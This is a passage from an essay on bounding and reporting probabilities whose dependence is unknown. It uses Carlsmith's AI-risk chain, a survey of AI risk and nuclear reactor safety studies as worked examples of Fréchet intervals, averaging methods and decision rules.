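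Bates had taken the geometric mean of odds rather than probabilities, which gives 50% here. That method fails in a less symmetrical case that Rheingans-Yoo described. A player wins only if a fair coin and a second coin both land heads, and the second coin is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, but Bates's method gives about 9%. Someone who trusted the 9% would refuse a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, although the bet gains $5 on average.

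The geometric mean of odds has some support as a way to combine several people's forecasts of the same event. Commenters cited two large tests in which it did better than the ordinary mean or the median. Rheingans-Yoo accepted it for that purpose and proposed pooling the answers to each question geometrically, then taking an ordinary mean over whatever uncertainty remains about the chain.

Bates replied that any average only partly describes the distribution, and kept a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds. He was mainly concerned that a 10% risk may hide two very different situations. He compared it to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire, then learning that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if somebody else did. The buyer would want to find out who did the wiring.

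The comparison works for houses because the electrician is a fact about the world. It is less clear what a simulated chain describes. If the chains stand for possible worlds, as Bates says, the overall probability is their ordinary mean. If they stand for opinions, nobody holds most of them, since each combines answers from up to six people. One commenter pointed out that a respondent who says 50% may be sure the true risk is 50%, or may think it equally likely to be 1% or 99%. The survey recorded the same answer in both cases, so the spread between respondents cannot show how much the risk itself varies between worlds.

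Geometric averages are also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When a commenter asked Bates to drop the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, his central estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He acknowledged this as an important limitation he had overlooked. He also agreed that almost everyone who took the survey had put the overall risk above 1.6%.

### Respondents who did not condition enough

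Erik Jenner raised the other kind of dependence. In any large survey, he argued, some people will answer close to 50% because anything else feels overconfident, and some will not condition enough on the earlier steps even when the question tells them to. Drawing answers at random then spreads the low ones across the simulated chains. He guessed that the same survey built around a model with many alternative routes to catastrophe would give far higher but equally unreliable figures. He proposed using several models, weighted by how plausible people find them.

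Bates replied that he had deliberately held the model's structure fixed, and that treating other structures properly would take a separate essay. He was not convinced that a model with more routes would raise the risk of this catastrophe, since some of the added routes might instead make deliberate misuse more likely. He agreed to narrow two of his broader claims to the scenario he had studied.

If the steps are positively dependent, a respondent who fails to condition on the earlier steps gives probabilities that are too low. Someone who makes this error on the third step has probably made it on the fourth and fifth too. Keeping each person's answers together preserves this pattern but does not correct it, so the 17.3% may still be too low, even as a summary of what the respondents would think if they had conditioned fully.

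### Bounds in place of random draws

An analyst with the table of answers can bound the mean risk without assuming that the answers are independent. The upper bound is found by sorting the answers to each question from lowest to highest, multiplying across the rows, and averaging the products. Apart from gaps in the data, this bound must be at least 17.3%, because the respondents' own combinations are one possible arrangement of the answers. It cannot exceed the lowest of the average answers to the six questions.

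The geometric mean of the probabilities gives a lower bound, the Jensen floor, which stays the same however the answers are combined. It is always lower than the geometric mean of odds, so for this survey it is a little under 1.6%. Bates's headline figure is therefore close to the lowest mean risk that his respondents' separate answers allow. The floor is also very sensitive to extreme answers. If one of the 42 respondents changed an answer from 1% to 0.01%, the ordinary average for that question would fall by only 0.02 percentage points, but the floor would fall by a tenth of its value. A single answer of zero would make the floor zero, though Bates had changed every 0% to 1% before he began.

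Bounding his other claim, that the risk is probably below 3%, requires bounding the distribution of the product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum whose terms have known distributions but unknown dependence. Liu, Liu and Teng explain in *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* (2025) that the problem is much harder with three or more terms than with two, the case Makarov's result covers. Explicit formulas exist only for some shapes of distribution, such as those whose density only rises or only falls. For other shapes, researchers approximate the bounds numerically. One method, the rearrangement algorithm, lists values from each term's distribution and repeatedly re-sorts each list in the opposite order to the total of the others.

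The logarithm of a uniform probability has a density that only rises, so the bounds for six uniform steps can be worked out exactly.

| Dependence between the six estimates | Mean risk | Chance that the risk is below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1.6% | 86% |
| Perfect dependence | 14.3% | 56% |
| Unknown | 0.25–14.3% | 21–100% |

The 21% comes from putting the lowest 21% of every step's values in the same cases and arranging the rest so that high values of some steps offset low values of others, which makes the product 3% in all the remaining cases. Under perfect dependence, the risk is still more likely than not to be below 3%, although the mean is nine times as high as under independence. So in this example, Bates's claim about the typical case is more robust than his best estimate, but it does not hold under every dependence.

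These bounds cover every way of combining the respondents' answers, but not a mistake that all the respondents share. They also assume that each answer is properly conditional. If that is in doubt, the analyst can treat each respondent as a scenario and use the scenario method described earlier. For a respondent whose answers matched the averages in the survey table, the Fréchet interval would run from 0 to 57%.

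## Reporting a wide interval and deciding with it

If Carlsmith's six figures are overall probabilities of positively dependent steps, his chain has a probability between 5.1% and 40%. A reader who sees only that interval cannot tell where it came from or what would change it. Reactor engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the Reactor Safety Study inscrutable because it was very hard to follow any calculation through it. They also complained that its executive summary, by far the most widely read part, did not stress the uncertainties enough and so lent itself to misuse.

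### What to state alongside the interval

An analyst should give each input as a number or a range, with its source, its date and a definition of the event. The analyst should also note what the estimator conditioned on, and any doubt about whether the estimator did so. Iskandar argues for keeping what is known about each input separate from what is known about the dependence, since the evidence for the two is usually different.

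The analyst should then state the dependence assumption wherever the calculation combines events, and give a reason for it. Ferson and colleagues write the assumption into the formula. Vertical bars around an "and" or an "or" mean independence, forward slashes mean perfect dependence, backslashes mean opposite dependence, and an unmarked symbol means no assumption. Readers can then see which combinations rely on a judgement about dependence.

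Whether the bounds are sharp also matters, because more calculation may narrow an interval that is not sharp, but only more evidence can narrow one that is. Bounds that are sharp given some facts may not be sharp once more facts are added, so the analyst has to say which facts the bounds are based on.

For Carlsmith's chain, a short statement could read: "The six probabilities are Carlsmith's, from April 2021. He gave them as conditional on the earlier steps, but we treat them as overall probabilities in case he did not adjust them enough. We assume positive dependence because the steps share causes, such as competition between developers. The probability of the whole chain is then between 5.1% and 40%. Without that assumption, the range is 0 to 40%. Both ranges are sharp for these six numbers, but neither uses the fact that some steps cannot happen without others."

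### Common misreadings

Readers used to statistics may mistake the interval for a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and it usually shrinks as the sample grows. A Fréchet interval always contains the true value, provided the inputs are right, and collecting more data on each event separately does not shrink it. An engineer with perfect but separate records of two valves would still not know how often they fail together.

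Another mistake is to use the midpoint of the interval as an estimate. Suppose three steps each have probability 0.5. They can happen or fail in eight combinations, and with unknown dependence each combination has a probability between 0 and 0.5. The eight midpoints are all 0.25 and add up to 2, but the true probabilities must add up to 1. The midpoints therefore cannot all be good estimates, and the marginals give no reason to prefer one over the others.

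Even a wide interval allows only for the unknown dependence and whatever ranges the analyst put on the inputs. Ferson and colleagues describe their bounds as certain to contain the true value so long as the input intervals contain the true rates and the model that combines them is correct. If steps 3 and 5 of Carlsmith's chain should each have had a probability of 56% instead of 40%, the upper limit would be 56%, and the true probability could lie well outside the published interval. The interval also doesn't account for routes that the analyst left out. Lewis and colleagues write that nobody can construct a fault tree that is complete in the mathematical sense, so its results are always open to doubt for that reason.

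### Whether the interval is too wide to be useful

Critics often complain that a range such as 0 to 40% is too wide to be useful. Williamson, whose algorithms for p-boxes appeared earlier, conceded in 1989 that bounds can quickly become loose. He thought this showed "the danger, even in simple problems, of assuming independence" to get a single value. On this view, a narrower answer requires more evidence.

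Ferson and colleagues see a practical benefit in assuming nothing about dependence by default. If the result is too uncertain to support a decision, people have a reason to review the evidence or collect more. Assuming independence from the start removes that reason, because the answer already looks precise.

This reply works only if the analyst has used everything they know. Ferson and colleagues say that analysts should make no assumption only where they cannot justify a more specific one, and that leaving out available information makes it easier for decision-makers to ignore the result. If an analyst knows that two steps share a cause but still reports 0 to 40%, the interval is correct but wider than it should be.

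### Independence as the neutral assumption

Some analysts defend assuming independence by appealing to a principle the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. He argued that, given limited information, one should choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the information. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and for a joint distribution it is the sum of −p log p over all the combinations. When only the marginals are known, the distribution with the greatest entropy makes the events independent. For the permit and the loan, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the entropy is 1.60 bits under independence, 1.49 under opposite dependence and 1.16 under perfect dependence.

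But the answer depends on how the analyst lists the possibilities. Suppose the builder splits "permit and loan" into "the project finishes on time" and "the project finishes late". There are now five possibilities instead of four, and the distribution with the greatest entropy gives the pair a probability of 0.585 instead of 0.56. The more detailed list has created some positive dependence, although the evidence has not changed.

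Maximum entropy also gives odd results when the analyst knows the direction of the dependence. Independence is the limiting case of positive dependence, so it still satisfies the condition and has the greatest entropy. An analyst who learns that Carlsmith's steps are positively dependent would therefore keep reporting 5.1%, even though that is now the lowest value consistent with the evidence.

A maximum entropy distribution that is neutral about the combinations may be far from neutral about the outcome. For the two safety valves, it puts joint failure at once in a million demands, which is a strong claim to make without knowing anything about how the valves are related. Maximum entropy is easier to defend when someone must supply one complete distribution, for example to start a simulation, and errors in either direction are about equally harmful.

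### Forecasters who already have a joint distribution

Another objection comes from the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people whose betting prices break the rules of probability can be sold a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. On this view, a coherent forecaster has a probability for the whole chain as well as for each step, so the dependence is never unknown.

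The betting argument leads to the Fréchet interval. Suppose a forecaster trades tickets that each pay $100 if a given event happens. She will buy or sell a permit ticket for $70, a loan ticket for $80, and a ticket on both events for $45. An opponent can buy the ticket on both events from her and sell her the other two, which leaves him with $105. If both events happen, he pays out $200 and collects $100. If only one happens, he pays out $100. He keeps $5 in either case, and the whole $105 if neither event happens.

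If she prices the joint ticket at $75, he sells it to her and buys a permit ticket for $70. Whenever he has to pay out on the joint ticket, his permit ticket also pays, so again he gains at least $5. He cannot guarantee a gain if her price is anywhere from $50 to $70. Coherence therefore limits her to the Fréchet interval but does not favor $56, the price under independence.

She also does not have to name a single price. In the theory of imprecise probabilities that the statistician Peter Walley set out in 1991, the lowest price at which a person would sell a bet may be higher than the highest price at which they would buy it. A forecaster who would buy the joint ticket for up to $50 and sell it for $70 or more cannot suffer a sure loss. People who think a rational person needs a single price will not accept this, and they have a point when someone has to either buy or sell.

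Both sides can accept a more modest reply. Even if the forecaster has a complete joint distribution in mind, her readers have only a few published numbers, and the interval follows from those. She can remove the interval by publishing the properly conditioned probabilities.

### Extreme dependence as an implausible case

The ends of the interval can look far-fetched. Carlsmith's chain would have a probability of 40% only if steps 3 and 5 happened in exactly the same cases and all the other steps happened in those cases too.

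An analyst who finds this implausible is making a claim about dependence, and can state it as a number. If they think the chance of step 5 given step 3 is at most 80%, they can lower the upper limit to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, and if they think it is at most 60%, they can lower it to 24%. Excluding only the exact extreme has almost no effect on the limit, because arrangements close to it give values close to 40%.

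Perfect dependence can also be realistic. It holds whenever one step cannot happen without another, as with steps 4 and 5 of Carlsmith's chain.

### Picking a value inside the bounds

Many users want one number, and analysts have tried to supply it by choosing a value between the bounds. The best-known attempt is in the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report on accident risks at US power plants, which has an appendix on bounding techniques for failures with a common cause.

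Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, explain the method using the example of an operator who may leave two valves closed after maintenance. The lower bound is the product of the two error probabilities, and the upper bound is the smaller of them. When the study's analysts judged the errors to be "loosely coupled", they took the geometric mean of the bounds. They justified this by assuming that the true value was lognormally distributed between the bounds, with the geometric mean as its median. For bounds of 5.1% and 40%, the method gives √(0.051 × 0.40), or about 14%.

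According to Samanta and Mitra, Lewis and colleagues criticised the choice of the geometric mean as arbitrary and pointed out that the lower bound could be absurdly low. A very low lower bound pulls the estimate down even if nobody believes it. If each valve error has probability 1%, the bounds are 0.01% and 1% and the estimate is 0.1%, so the second error has a 10% chance given the first. If each error has probability 0.01%, that chance falls to 1%. The method thus assumes, for no stated reason, that the errors become less closely related as the operator becomes more reliable.

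Data on hardware failures did not show this pattern. Samanta and Mitra describe a competing model that treats dependent failures as a fixed share of all failures. Its developers estimated the share for six types of component, and it was mostly between 10% and 20%. For two components that each fail once in 100,000 demands, a share of 10% implies that both fail about once in a million demands, while the geometric mean implies about once in 32 million. Samanta and Mitra doubted that this model suited operator errors either, though its estimate of dependence came from failure records.

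They proposed trying several distributions and reporting the spread of the results. They treated the bounds as the 5% and 95% points of each distribution, which repeats the confidence-interval mistake because it gives a 5% chance that the joint probability exceeds its upper bound, which is impossible. The choice of distribution also makes a large difference. With a normal distribution, the central value is the midpoint, which is about 0.5% for the two valves with 1% error rates, five times the geometric mean.

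For Carlsmith's chain, the midpoint of the interval is about 23% and the geometric mean of its bounds is 14%, and there are no failure records to support choosing one over the other. If the analyst drops the assumption of positive dependence, the lower bound is zero, so the geometric mean is also zero no matter how high the upper bound is. Lewis and colleagues recommended that, where data are inadequate, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge and not be pressed to quantify what they can only bound.

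### When the interval crosses a threshold

A decision often depends only on whether a probability is above or below some threshold. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a programme costing 1 unit would certainly prevent it. The programme is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. With unknown dependence, the interval is 0 to 40%, which includes values on both sides of 1%, so it does not settle the decision. With positive dependence, the interval is 5.1% to 40%, so the programme is worthwhile at every value in it. The analyst can then decide without a better estimate, but must be right that the dependence is positive.

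If the programme costs 10 units, the threshold is 10%, which falls inside the interval. Whether anyone acts may then depend on who has the burden of proof. A regulator who permits an activity only when its risk is demonstrably below 10% would refuse the activity, while one who intervenes only when the risk is demonstrably above 10% would allow it.

The analyst next needs to find out which further fact would reduce the uncertainty most. *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) describes a method called pinching, in which the analyst pretends to know an uncertain input exactly, repeats the calculation and sees how much the uncertainty in the result shrinks. The analyst can do the same with the joint probability of two steps. The next table does this for four pairs, assuming that the remaining steps are positively dependent on the pair and on each other.

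| Pair whose joint probability the analyst learns | Values it could have | Chain's interval at the lowest value | Chain's interval at the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 3 and 5 | 16–40% | 5.1–16% | 12.8–40% |
| Steps 3 and 4 | 26–40% | 5.1–26% | 7.9–40% |
| Steps 1 and 4 | 42–65% | 5.1–40% | 7.9–40% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 52–65% | 5.1–40% | 6.4–40% |

Steps 3 and 5 are the pair to investigate because they are the least likely steps, together set the upper limit, and are the only pair in the table that could settle the decision. If step 5 has at least a 78% chance given step 3, the whole interval lies above 10%. Ferson and Tucker note that the analyst has to choose how to measure the reduction in uncertainty. For a decision with a threshold, the useful measure is whether the interval could clear the threshold, which may differ from how much the interval narrows.

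Showing that the risk is below 10% would take much more work, because the analyst would need a reliable joint probability for at least four of the six steps. Under positive dependence, steps 3 and 5 happen together at least 16% of the time, so learning the probability of this pair cannot bring the upper limit below 16%. Three steps are not enough either, since the lowest possible joint probability for any three is 10.4%.

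Some joint probabilities follow from the definitions of the steps. Step 5 cannot happen without steps 1 and 4, so if its overall probability is 40%, steps 1, 4 and 5 all happen 40% of the time. Steps 1, 4, 5 and 6 all happen 38% of the time if the 95% for step 6 is conditional on step 5. Assuming positive dependence for the other two steps then puts the probability of the whole chain between 12.2% and 38%, which is above the threshold. But a 40% overall probability for step 5 was clearly not Carlsmith's view, so the analyst should correct that figure before using the bounds.

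### Rules for choosing between options

Sometimes a decision must be made before more evidence is available. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when a probability is known only to lie in a range, and these rules can lead to different choices. In the earlier example, the threshold is 10% and the chain's probability p is between 5.1% and 40%. We can extend that example with a cheaper programme that costs 6 units and halves the risk.

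| Option | Expected loss | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100p | 5.1 | 40 |
| Cheaper programme | 6 + 50p | 8.6 | 26 |
| Full programme | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Interval dominance rejects an option if its lowest expected loss is greater than the highest expected loss of some other option. Here it rejects none of the options. When the full programme cost 1 unit, it rejected the option of doing nothing, because that option's lowest expected loss, 5.1, was greater than 1.

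The rule can keep options that are clearly worse, because it compares ranges of loss without requiring the same p for both options. If the cheaper programme cost 1 unit, its loss would range from 3.6 to 21, which overlaps the range for doing nothing. Yet it would be better than doing nothing whenever p is above 2%, which covers the whole interval. Walley therefore preferred a stricter rule, maximality, which rejects an option if another option is better at every p in the interval.

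The maximin rule chooses the option with the best worst case. The highest losses are 40, 26 and 10, so it selects the full programme. The rule is simple and always gives an answer, but it uses only the upper end of the interval. It would still select the full programme at a cost of 25 units, although the loss from doing nothing could be as low as 5.1. Evidence of positive dependence would not change the choice here, because it raises only the lower bound.

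The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed keeping every option that is best for at least one probability in the range, and he called such options E-admissible. Doing nothing is best if p is below 10%, and the full programme is best if p is above 10%. Levi's rule rejects the cheaper programme because it is never best. At 10% it loses 11 units while the other two lose 10, and at any other value at least one of them also loses less than it does.

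Walley's rule, maximality, keeps the cheaper programme because neither alternative is better at every p. The cheaper programme beats the full one when p is below 8% and beats doing nothing when p is above 12%. People who like to hedge may prefer maximality for this reason. Defenders of Levi's rule, E-admissibility, can answer that no single belief about the risk would justify the hedge at that price. If the cheaper programme cost 4 units, it would be the best option for any p between 8% and 12%, and E-admissibility would keep it too.

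Levi's rule still leaves two opposite options, but he allowed the decision-maker to choose between them on other grounds, such as their worst cases. Here the full programme has the better worst case. Better information can make the choice between rules unnecessary. If the analyst learns that step 5 has an 80% chance given step 3, the chain's interval becomes 10.3% to 32%. Doing nothing then loses at least 10.3 units and the cheaper programme at least 11.1, so all four rules select the full programme.
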